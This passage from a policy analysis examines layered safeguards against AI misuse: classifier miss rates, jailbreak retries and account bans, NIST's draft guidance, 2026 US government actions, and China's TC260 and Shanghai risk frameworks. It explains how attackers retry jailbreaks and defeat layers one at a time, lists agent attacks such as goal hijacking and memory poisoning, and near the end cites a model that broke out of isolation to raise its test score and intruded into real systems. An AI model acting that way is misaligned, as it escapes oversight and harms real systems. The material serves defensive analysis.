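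Buying a classifier from another company may remove some of these connections, but the NRC warns that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. In 1998, the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee had a common-cause failure in two kinds of feedwater pump, one driven by an electric motor and the other by a steam turbine. Both failed because of their packing, the material that seals the pump shaft. Two companies' classifiers could also share a weakness if both were built from the same open-weight model.

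### Attackers who try again

The product rule describes one attempt, but someone misusing a model can usually make several. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$
P = 1-(1-p)^n
$$

With a combined miss rate of 0.1%, an attacker needs about 690 attempts for an even chance of success. At 1.07%, the figure from the beta-factor example, about 65 are enough. Someone with automated tools could make 65 attempts quickly.

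Bengio and colleagues report a 50% success rate in ten tries, which the formula converts to about 6.7% per attempt. That rate is for prompt injection, which they define as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. Other researchers often reserve the term for instructions hidden in a web page or document that an AI agent reads, where the user may be the victim. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about people who ask a model for dangerous help. It also comes from developers' own reports on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the success rate fell slightly over that period.

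Anthropic's tests of its 2026 classifiers produced a far lower rate, one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, but the rates are not directly comparable because Anthropic's tests set a stricter standard for success. One in 198,000 is also not a sensible estimate of the chance that the next attempt will succeed, because the tester who found the vulnerability, or anyone who learned of it, could have used it again.

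Attempts are rarely independent, which changes how much a retry limit helps. The table compares three invented groups of attackers, each of which succeeds within ten attempts half the time.

| Attackers | Succeed within 3 attempts | Succeed within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has the same 6.7% chance | 19% | 50% |
| The chance starts at 1.2% and grows by 1.2 points with each attempt | 7% | 50% |
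| Half arrive with a jailbreak that always works; the others never succeed | 50% | 50% |

A ban after three failures works best against people who learn by trial and error, because it stops them while they are still bad at jailbreaking. It does nothing against someone who already has a working jailbreak. Developers cannot distinguish these groups by measuring success in ten attempts, so they need the results of each attempt, in order.

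### When another layer reduces safety

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding a layer can do harm, not just make no difference. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could backfire in three ways.

Adding redundant safeguards can create three problems. First, an additional component can introduce a fault that disables the whole system. An aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose all its power, but more likely to have an engine fire that destroys it. Similarly, every new guard is another person who might help the attackers. The second problem is social shirking, where people do less because they expect others to do the job. The third is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected.

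Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, illustrates shirking with Genesis, a NASA spacecraft that crashed on its return to Earth in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that their number was part of the problem, although the crash alone cannot prove that. A fourth danger, he adds, is that conscientious employees will bypass security measures that prevent them from working, for example by propping open locked doors and writing down complicated passwords.

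Shirking is a possible risk among the people who set classifier thresholds, rather than in the software itself. An engineer may accept a higher miss rate because account review comes later, while the review team assumes that the classifier has already caught the serious cases. A company may also release a more capable model because it has classifiers. This is not necessarily reckless, but the added risk depends on how reliably the classifiers work, as with Anthropic's Fable. Norman's fourth danger would arise if approved researchers, tired of blocked questions, began to share accounts or look for jailbreaks.

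An extra layer also blocks more honest users, because any layer can stop a request. If three independent classifiers each wrongly block 0.05% of harmless exchanges, together they block about 0.15%. On a service with 10 million harmless exchanges a day, that means nearly 15,000 wrongly blocked exchanges, compared with 5,000 for a single classifier. Layers that make different mistakes are better at stopping attackers, but for the same reason they produce more false alarms. The company may then loosen the layers in response to complaints.

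Sagan's critics accepted that guards affect one another but doubted that the effects were large enough to matter. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that no public data measured these effects. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried other assumptions and got very different results.

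| Number of guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points from everyone | Each addition multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies it by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Hiring a sixth guard leaves the site defenceless in the first version and almost perfectly protected in the last. Bunn found the first version implausible because many sites around the world employ large numbers of guards, and their experienced managers would hardly do so if a handful were enough to make everyone useless. He also described how more guards can improve security. Guards who think they can win are more likely to stay and fight, and a site with a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task, which limits what one traitor can do.

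In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan later built a computer simulation of Sagan's argument. Faults that disable everything made security decline as the guard force grew, and shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation caused no decline by itself but left the system more vulnerable to a shared fault. The simulation shows that Sagan's mechanisms could produce the result he feared, but not how often they do, because Ghaffarzadegan wrote them into the model's equations and had no security data to set their strength.

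Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, went further, arguing that redundancy, as Sagan used the word, had little relevance to nuclear security. Among other things, he doubted whether each guard could do the whole job alone, as a spare pump can. The same doubt applies to many AI safeguards. For example, a log and its reviewer form one layer because neither is useful without the other.

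Bunn advised staging mock attacks, run by people independent of the guards, instead of arguing from first principles. A developer can run a similar test by sending the same misuse attempts through its safeguards with and without one layer, then comparing the results. This would show whether that layer stops anything the others miss. The comparison would not detect shirking, which guards tend to avoid when they know they are being tested.

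### Different evidence, hidden layers and costly retries

Knight and Leveson objected to relying on chance to produce diversity, not to diversity itself. They noted that hardware designers look systematically for common failures and then change their designs to remove them. For AI safeguards, the most promising changes give layers different evidence. Two classifiers that read the same prompt can both miss the same disguised request. Account review can examine a customer's earlier requests and payment details, which may look suspicious even when the latest prompt does not. A DNA supplier can examine the order, though it sees neither the conversation nor the account.

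Such layers are not completely independent either, since one false identity may get past both account review and a DNA supplier. But the attacker now has to disguise the request well and present a convincing false identity, and may be better at one than the other.

Attackers can sometimes defeat layered AI safeguards one layer at a time. A combination lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel when each dial is right needs at most 30 attempts. A developer can withhold that kind of feedback by giving the same response whichever layer blocked a request. Delayed account review has a similar effect, since the attacker does not know which request raised suspicion.

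Concealing safeguards has drawbacks. Honest customers may not learn why the service refused them or how to appeal, and outside researchers cannot test a layer they do not know exists. Nuclear regulators face the same conflict when they keep the details of an assumed attack secret, and a developer can adopt their solution of giving inspectors confidential access. Secrets also leak, so a layer that works only while hidden deserves less credit than one that still works after attackers learn about it.

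Account bans make retries harder. Suppose a service closes an account after three failed attempts, and every attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker with a 6.7% chance per attempt will need about five accounts on average. At 1.07%, the attacker will need about 31, and at 0.1%, more than 330. Better layers and stricter bans therefore reinforce each other, because every improvement in the layers increases the number of accounts the attacker must obtain.

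How much this matters depends on how hard it is to open a new account. If it takes only an email address, opening 31 accounts is a minor inconvenience. Requiring an identity check or a payment card makes it harder, but organised groups have run thousands of fake accounts, and an attacker may instead move to a provider with weaker safeguards.

Automatic bans will also catch innocent people. A customer who makes 1,000 harmless requests a month, on a service that wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, will average one false alarm every two months. If the alarms fall at random, about 1.4% of such customers will have three or more in a given month. The rate will be much higher for penetration testers and biologists. Having a person review the third alarm before the ban takes effect would protect most innocent customers, but an attacker could keep trying until the review unless the service suspended access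 in the meantime.

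## United States: draft guidance on misuse and government access before release

US policy on misuse has developed along two separate lines. NIST's voluntary draft guidance describes how developers should protect their models. In 2026 the Trump administration concentrated instead on who gets access to powerful models before their public release, and its June order on the subject does not mention the guidance.

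### The seven objectives of NIST AI 800-1

The guidance, NIST AI 800-1, came from the US AI Safety Institute, then NIST's unit for testing advanced models. In the second draft, of January 2025, NIST sets developers seven objectives:

1. Identify how people might misuse the model, before training it.
2. Plan how to manage that risk, including the time and resources needed.
3. Protect the model from theft and break-ins, where these would matter.
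4. Measure the model's dangerous abilities and test its safeguards.
5. Mitigate the risk before each deployment.
6. Monitor for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages misuse risk.

These objectives cover twenty practices, each with recommendations and examples of the records a developer could keep. A developer may use other practices if it can explain why they work at least as well.

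The first objective produces a set of threat profiles. Each names a kind of attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks a model could help with and the harm that would follow. The developer then estimates how much the model adds to the existing risk. In its appendix on cyber misuse, NIST works through a simple case in which a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes only 80% as long, so the number of attacks rises by a factor of

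$$
\frac{1}{1-0.2} = 1.25
$$

If harm rises in proportion, the model's marginal risk is a quarter of the existing harm from such attacks. The actual increase could be smaller if the additional targets are harder to break into, or larger if cheaper attacks attract more attackers.

Nearly two years later, NIST has still not issued a final version. It had taken its definition of the models the draft covers from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, describes an apparent shift since then from AI safety to AI security.

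### Deciding whether to release a model

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in hospital software. Under Objective 5, NIST recommends that the developer match its safeguards to the risk and have evidence that they work before relying on them. The evidence can come from red-teaming or from how similar safeguards have performed on comparable models already in use.

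NIST advises that red-teamers should have the skills for the task, be independent of the developer and have no reason to want the safeguards to pass. They should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If attackers would have more time or money than the testers, the developer can compensate by giving the testers extra access or breaking a hard task into easier pieces.

NIST also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a finished product. Comparing these results shows how much the safeguards achieve together, but not what each one adds to the others.

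The next step is to estimate the residual risk of the planned release. With the same safeguards, the hospital model poses less risk if only fifty vetted security firms can use it than if anyone with an email address can. If the developer adds a safeguard at this stage, it should consider repeating the red-team exercise.

If the remaining risk is too high, the developer should consider changing or delaying the release. It could add safeguards, take more time to estimate the risk or give fewer users access. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety, with a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain.

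The draft gives no figure for this margin or for the risk level it should sit below. Each organisation applies its own risk tolerance, which may reflect its legal duties. Two companies with identical models and test results could therefore make opposite decisions and both follow the guidance.

### Watching for misuse after release

Objective 6 has five practices. The first is monitoring, for which NIST favours lightweight automated scanning followed by human checks, partly to protect users' privacy. Developers should periodically test whether this monitoring works, including by red-teaming. They should also ask the cloud services and hosting platforms that distribute a model to watch for misuse and share what they find. This is especially important for open-weight models.

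The second practice is a plan for responding to incidents. The company decides in advance who is responsible, prepares for new kinds of misuse and considers holding emergency drills, as nuclear plants do. It should also plan for cases in which it cannot reduce access to the model, such as when it has already published the weights. It can still use what it learns from an incident to decide whether to publish the weights of its next model.

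The other three practices concern people who find problems. The company sets up a channel for reporting misuse and weaknesses, and protects and rewards people who report them. It offers a safe harbour, which is a published promise not to sue outside researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. It also pays bounties to people who find flaws.

Without a safe harbour, account review can hinder outside testing. A researcher looking for a jailbreak produces the same pattern of repeated attempts as an attacker, so a service that bans accounts after three failures will ban both. NIST suggests going further and giving vetted researchers versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Those accounts need extra protection, because anyone who stole one would face fewer safeguards than an ordinary user.

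### Six groups of mitigations

In Appendix B, NIST sorts examples of mitigations into six groups. It warns that their effectiveness varies widely and that the list is incomplete.

| Group | Examples | Does it act at deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the model's training | Data filtering, refusal training, unlearning, resistance to fine-tuning | No |
| Detect and block attempted misuse | Classifiers, human review, limits on offending accounts | Yes |
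| Limit access to the model's capabilities | Vetted users, restrictions on fine-tuning, rolling back a model | Yes, though limits on staff access start earlier |
| Release the model in stages | A small audience first; a hosted service before downloadable weights | Yes |
| Work with others on real-world protections | Fixing flaws in infrastructure, DNA screening, measures against fraud | No, it acts in society |
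| Stop developing the model | Delaying or changing the development plan | No, it is a governance decision |

Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but NIST acknowledges that they can do only so much with it. Many organisations install patches slowly, and many old systems can no longer receive them. A head start of a few months may not help a hospital with such a system.

For chemistry and biology, the guidance varies access controls with the kind of help a model provides. Searching the scientific literature has many legitimate uses, so a basic identity check and monitoring may be enough. Troubleshooting laboratory work could do more harm, so NIST suggests also checking the user's institution and monitoring more closely. Help with evading DNA screening has almost no legitimate use and may call for heavy restrictions.

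### Layers without a test of independence

NIST comes close to recommending defence in depth. It advises developers to consider safeguards before, during and after training, and again when the model becomes part of a product. The appendix on chemistry and biology says that organisations typically combine several safeguards. The cyber appendix adds that refusals and filters may need support from other mitigations, because honest and malicious requests can look alike. It also recommends "layered and adaptable defensive mechanisms" that developers can update as attackers change their methods.

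NIST's draft guidance does not require the layers to fail independently. A company could build a prompt classifier, an answer classifier and refusal training from the same examples, count them as safeguards at several stages, and still follow every recommendation on the subject. NIST also sets no maximum miss rate for a single layer or for the whole set. The most useful part of the guidance here is that it calls for evidence before a company relies on a safeguard, so a company cannot count a layer merely because it exists. But evidence about each layer separately does not show that the layers fail independently, so it does not justify multiplying their miss rates together.

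NIST suggests that an AI model that designs a DNA sequence could attach a signed digital certificate recording where the design came from and what the user intended. This would connect two layers of safeguards and give the DNA supplier evidence that it otherwise lacks. But if the supplier relaxed its own checks for orders with a certificate, a user who had deceived the AI developer could get past the supplier more easily too.

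### Comments on the first draft

Some of these gaps had already come up in the public comments. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, most of them researchers at GovAI, argued in comments to NIST on the first draft that developers of the most capable models should publish a safety framework and prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They said developers of less capable models could follow a lighter version.

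They also worried that developers would not know whether the guidance applied to them. At least 180 publicly released models already met the technical part of the definition, which covers how a model learns and its size. The definition also required a model to be good enough at dangerous tasks, which was a matter of judgement, and companies might err on the side of caution. The researchers proposed naming some models that were likely to be in scope, such as any trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while keeping some of the ambiguity.

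Schuett and colleagues' other main objection was to risk thresholds, limits defined by the probability and severity of harm. They did not want release decisions to depend on comparing an estimate with such a limit, and proposed that NIST also cover capability thresholds. This is sensible while estimates of misuse risk are so poor. However, a capability threshold does not indicate whether the safeguards are good enough once a model crosses it.

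The second draft met some of these requests. NIST added advice for cloud providers and for companies that build on other developers' models, and asked developers to match mitigations to expected abilities. The draft let developers set the levels of ability themselves, kept the old definition of the models in scope and did not ask for a safety case. The nearest equivalent is a record of why the company judged the risk of a release acceptable. A safety case would have been a natural place to examine independence.

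Schuett and colleagues also wanted NIST to say that parts of the guidance might suit specialised biological design tools. NIST kept these tools out of scope, although they depend more than chatbots do on the access controls the guidance describes.

### Testing by agreement

The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and remained part of NIST. Under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the government gets access to major new models for testing before and after their public release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that this testing began in 2024 and that other labs joined later.

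The agreements provide limited outside inspection. Participation is voluntary, so a developer can stay out. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reporting of the tests. A good result in government testing may be useful to the company and the government, but customers and other researchers cannot judge how hard the test was.

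### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber security and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the country ahead in AI.

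The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for early access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners;
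- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days of government testing therefore come before release to trusted partners. These selected defenders may get the model well before the public does.

The length of this period was disputed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. A longer period gives testers a better chance of finding a weakness but delays defenders' access as well as attackers'. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks, and that important developers may decline to take part. It adds that the sensitive information collected in federal systems could attract attackers. Sagan's warning about extra guards applies here, since each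 new inspector is another possible source of a leak.

Only cyber abilities count towards the framework's threshold, so a model that could help a novice produce a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The Federal Register text does not specify which safeguards a covered model needs or what happens if the tests go badly.

Other parts of the order strengthen society's defences. It creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute patches. It also directs officials to make defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, available to organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These measures can work even if every safeguard on a model fails. However, the Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would pay for the clearinghouse.

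### Two interventions in one month

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Conner recounts in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic's suspension cut off Americans too. Access returned on 1 July.

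OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want limited release to become the long-term default, but considered it the best way to work with the administration towards wider access.

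Several analysts concluded that the United States now licensed frontier models in practice. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the limits on GPT-5.6 to settle whether the government had singled out Anthropic. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentator said he had been right to predict this when Trump signed the order. Yet the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to do so.

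Both positions can be right. The clause that rules out licensing applies only to the order's section on frontier models and does not limit the Commerce Department's existing powers over exports. OpenAI's restrictions followed a request, but a rival had just lost its two best models. Still, the framework did not exist until August, so these two cases show that the government was willing to intervene without it, but not how the framework works.

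Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a critic who called the withdrawal arbitrary licensing after the fact and suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of its models. The jailbreak that led to the controls provides another explanation, and the restrictions on OpenAI suggest that Anthropic was not the only target. Neither fact rules out that the dispute over military use affected how severely the government acted.

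The James Madison Institute argues that an administration able to hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* presents the government benchmark as a sound basis for the mandatory review that the order rules out. Even some in the industry began to miss Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

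### What each action adds

The government's actions affect different layers, and some put the government in a role that a company already had.

| Action | Layer it adds | What it replaces or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Outside inspection before and after release | Participation is voluntary |
| Access under the June order | Outside testing of cyber abilities; time for defenders to prepare | Leaves out biology and sets no safeguards |
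| Clearinghouse for software flaws | A barrier in society | Depends on funding and on users installing patches |
| Forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A power to halt that the company does not control | Overrides the company's own decision; cuts off lawful users |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Vetted access during the first release | Gives the government a decision that the company would otherwise make |

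Of these layers, the forced withdrawal depends least on the developer's own safeguards. A government department loses no revenue by ordering a company to suspend its best product, which the company may hesitate to do itself under commercial pressure. But like any halt after release, the withdrawal depends on someone discovering the problem first.

Government vetting adds less protection if it relies on the same evidence as the company's vetting. But the government may have intelligence about an applicant that the company lacks, and its check would then be a useful second layer. No public information indicates how the government chose the organisations that received GPT-5.6.

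### An unpublished framework

The White House announced in August that the voluntary framework was ready, on time. Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. In September a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published. Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that the companies that had read it were the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

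That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In November the administration declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There is good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government fears most. These reasons do not apply to the procedure, such as how a developer submits a model or challenges a decision. The operator of a nuclear site knows which threat it has to defend against, even though the public does not. A small AI developer that has not seen the framework cannot prepare in the same way.

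Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American testing could replace foreign testing instead of adding to it. Developers could then lose useful findings, such as the UK AI Security Institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

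## China: risk zones and the national safety governance framework

China has published its national framework in Chinese and English, whereas the American framework for early access is still unpublished. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out in September. TC260, the national committee for cyber security standards, works on the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

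TC260's framework has a similar name to the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* of July 2025, an older document in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed how developers should handle severe risks from the most capable models. TC260's framework covers a much wider range of risks, from chatbots that invent facts to robots that injure people. The Shanghai proposal is more specific about when a developer should tighten its controls or stop.

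### Environment, threat source and capability

The Shanghai framework breaks each risk into a deployment environment, a threat source and an enabling capability (E-T-C). Suppose a model can write working exploits for hospital software. This enabling capability stays the same wherever the model runs, but the environment and threat source can change. On a public hosted service, the threat source may be a gang of extortionists, and the environment includes the provider's classifiers and logs. If a hospital's security team runs the model on an isolated network, the most likely threat source is a dishonest employee. If the weights are downloadable, the gang can run the model in an environment with no safeguards.

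E-T-C analysis distinguishes these three cases, which a capability threshold alone would not. It also gives a developer more than one way to lower the risk, since changing who can access a model may be easier than removing a capability from it.

The analysis leads to two kinds of limit. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning by marking a concrete scenario that could lead to one. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report that applies the framework, uses the lines to define three zones.

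| Zone | Position of the model | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Has not crossed the yellow line | Release it routinely and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the yellow and red lines | Strengthen the mitigations and control the deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately lower |

The yellow zone provides a margin of safety if it is wide enough for someone to notice a model entering it. The laboratory's two technical reports came out nearly seven months apart. In the second, its researchers cite METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with 50% reliability doubles about every seven months. Task length is only a rough guide to dangerous ability, but if a yellow line sits less than one doubling below the red line, a model could cross both between reports. In that case, developers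 would have to run the tests themselves before each release to get any warning.

The zones set how much protection a model needs but not which safeguards should provide it. A company could respond to a yellow result by adding a classifier that fails in the same cases as its existing ones.

### The technical reports of 2025 and 2026

For the 2025 report, the laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July that year, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT. It looked at seven areas of risk, some of which, such as self-replication, concern loss of control. No model crossed a red line. The table shows the tests most directly related to misuse.

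| Test | What it measured | Zone in 2025 | February 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Breaking into servers to find a hidden piece of text | Green | New models tested |
| Autonomous cyber attack | Going from the analysis of a flaw to a working exploit without help | Green | 17 more complex scenarios |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Finding errors in biological protocols | Green | None |
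| Hazardous biological knowledge | Knowledge, reasoning and willingness to refuse | Yellow | None |
| Hazardous chemical knowledge | Knowledge, reasoning and willingness to refuse | Yellow | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models | Yellow | Ten new models tested |

The yellow results in biology and chemistry are less certain than they look in the table. The researchers wrote that they could not rule out the yellow zone for most models, and that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling. Anthropic had shown the same caution with Claude Opus 4.

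The knowledge test scores also combine a model's capability with its willingness to answer. That makes sense for a hosted model, whose users encounter its refusals, but is less informative for a downloadable one. Thirteen of the 18 models had downloadable weights, including all the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. If those models belong in the yellow zone, the framework requires controlled deployment, but nobody can control the deployment of weights that have already been released. Developers of open models therefore have to determine a model's zone before release, and a survey of models already in circulation comes too late for that decision.

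Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February under the same title, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They tested 13 newer models, eight of them from Chinese developers, and revised five of the seven areas. They did not revise biology and chemistry, so the least certain misuse finding did not change. The new overview table lists the risks without the previous year's zone markings.

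The cyber tests were more demanding this time. In the capture-the-flag challenges, each model controlled an agent inside a sealed test system running Kali Linux, an operating system with many security tools. These challenges represent the separate technical skills a model could use to help a human attacker. To measure what a model could do alone, the researchers used PACEbench, a set of simulated networks they had expanded to 32 environments.

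In the capture-the-flag challenges, models with stronger general reasoning did better. They solved easy and medium tasks quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They also tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at finding and correcting their own errors.

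The evaluation covered models released by the end of January 2026. In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview capable enough to restrict it to selected defenders, so a green result in cyber security was out of date within months.

Liu and colleagues also tried out mitigations, with mixed results:

- **Software repair.** One AI team attacks a system while another repairs it, over repeated rounds. This raised the success rate of the repairs.
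- **Persuasion.** A training method reduced the shift in opinions by up to 62.36% without harming general abilities. The tests in this update had models persuading other models, so the effect on people is unknown.
- **Agents.** Explicit safety reminders in an agent's instructions gave only superficial protection when the agent picked up unsafe habits or reused unsafe tools. A developer should not count such a reminder as a layer.

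None of these is a classifier, an identity check or an account review. The laboratory's results are therefore better evidence of how dangerous the models are than of how well a service built on them would withstand misuse.

### What the national framework covers

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cyber security week. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 came out in 2024 and 2025. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the state news agency's announcement, names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the internet regulator among the drafters, along with research institutes and companies.

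TC260 sorts AI risks into three types. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use AI. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. TC260 matches each type with technical countermeasures, and adds governance measures and separate guidelines for model developers, those who build and deploy applications, application operators, and users.

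A single case of misuse can fall under several risk categories. If a criminal jailbreaks a model to get an exploit for hospital software, the jailbreak falls under the model's inherent risks and the attack on the hospital under application risks. This is useful because it gives both parties a responsibility. The model's developer has to make the jailbreak harder, and the company that runs the application has to notice what the criminal is doing.

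CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster, describes the duties in more detail. Companies should build security into a product's design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal. They should be able to identify and trace content, and have internal rules and emergency procedures for detecting, locating and handling problems. Industry bodies are to pass on incident notices and other shared knowledge to users and security firms. This sharing addresses a gap that no company can close alone, since banning a criminal from one service does not warn other providers.

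The framework also allows for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new technology under supervision and correct mistakes before they do much harm. For the most serious dangers, TC260 wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to work together, and it calls for research into common rules on catastrophic risks.

According to TC260, AI lets cyber attackers run complex operations by giving orders in ordinary language, and it helps them adapt faster than defenders. TC260 says conventional defences therefore face structural failure, because they rely on fixed rules, known samples and set policies. In reliability engineering, this shared reliance would be called a common cause of failure. A company may have a firewall, a virus scanner and a network monitor, but if all three look for known patterns, an attack with new patterns can get past them all.

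### Grading risks by application

The committee wants protections to match the size of the risk, and grades risks by factors that include an AI system's setting, capability, and scale of use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that version 2.0 introduced these factors and five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. Version 3.0 has an appendix on the principles of grading.

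A tool that suggests recipes would rate low on such a scale. An agent that manages the networks of a hundred hospitals would rate high on every dimension, because the setting is critical, the agent acts on its own and a fault would affect many patients. The grading works well for accidents of this kind, where the harm occurs where the system is used.

Grading by capability, scale and setting fits misuse less well. A gang with a private copy of a capable model is a small-scale user, and may run it on a rented server that nobody has graded. The harm occurs in hospitals that never installed the system. Of the three dimensions, only capability would reflect the danger. E-T-C analysis handles this case better because the analyst must name a threat source, but it requires far more knowledge about attackers than a regulator can expect from every company that builds an application.

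### Open models and agents

Version 2.0 offered little on open models. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted TC260's warning that they make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", but was unsatisfied with the countermeasure, which was a sentence calling for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from open models. The think tank still thought that acknowledging misuse at all was significant.

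In version 3.0, the committee describes the problem more precisely and criticises both closed and open release. Only the developer designs a closed model's safety mechanisms, so their rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adapt them. With an open model, users can remove, weaken or bypass the mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy. Few official documents elsewhere discuss both weaknesses together. A government that recognises both has reason to ask developers of closed models to allow inspection and developers of open models to be cautious before release.

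The new version of TC260's framework also tightens the management of open-source software and supply chains and sets out prohibited acts in downloading and using open models, according to *News 1+1*, a programme on the state channel CCTV (interview reprinted in 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Such prohibitions can guide companies that want to behave well and give hosting platforms grounds for removing modified copies, but they do little to stop criminals who already plan to break the law.

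Beijing has reasons not to restrict open models much further. They help China spread its technical standards to developing countries and support its own chip industry, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. The think tank thinks the government may still introduce different rules for different tiers of model. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* concluded that the new export controls on AI that China introduced in October 2026 did not mean the end of open weights.

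Agents get much more space than before. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) quotes Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, who regards this as the main change since version 2.0 because models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. TC260 lists four groups of risks specific to agents:

- **Identity and permissions.** Someone steals an agent's credentials or impersonates it, or the agent has more authority than it needs.
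- **Planning.** The agent misunderstands its task, or an outsider diverts it to another goal.
- **Tools.** An attacker tampers with a tool or service that the agent calls on, or with the answers that come back.
- **Memory.** False information gets into the agent's stored records, or private information leaks out of them.

Most of these involve an attacker who uses someone else's agent against its owner. Account checks are weak against this because the account is genuine and its holder is honest. Narrow permissions help more, because an attacker cannot use an agent to delete a hospital's records if the agent lacks permission to delete them.

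A separate appendix on managing the risks of agents runs to nine pages in the Chinese text, three times as long as the one on grading. TC260 also covers agents that misbehave without an attacker. In one of its examples, a model broke out of isolation to improve its test score and intruded into real systems, which closely matches OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

### From advice to standards and inspections

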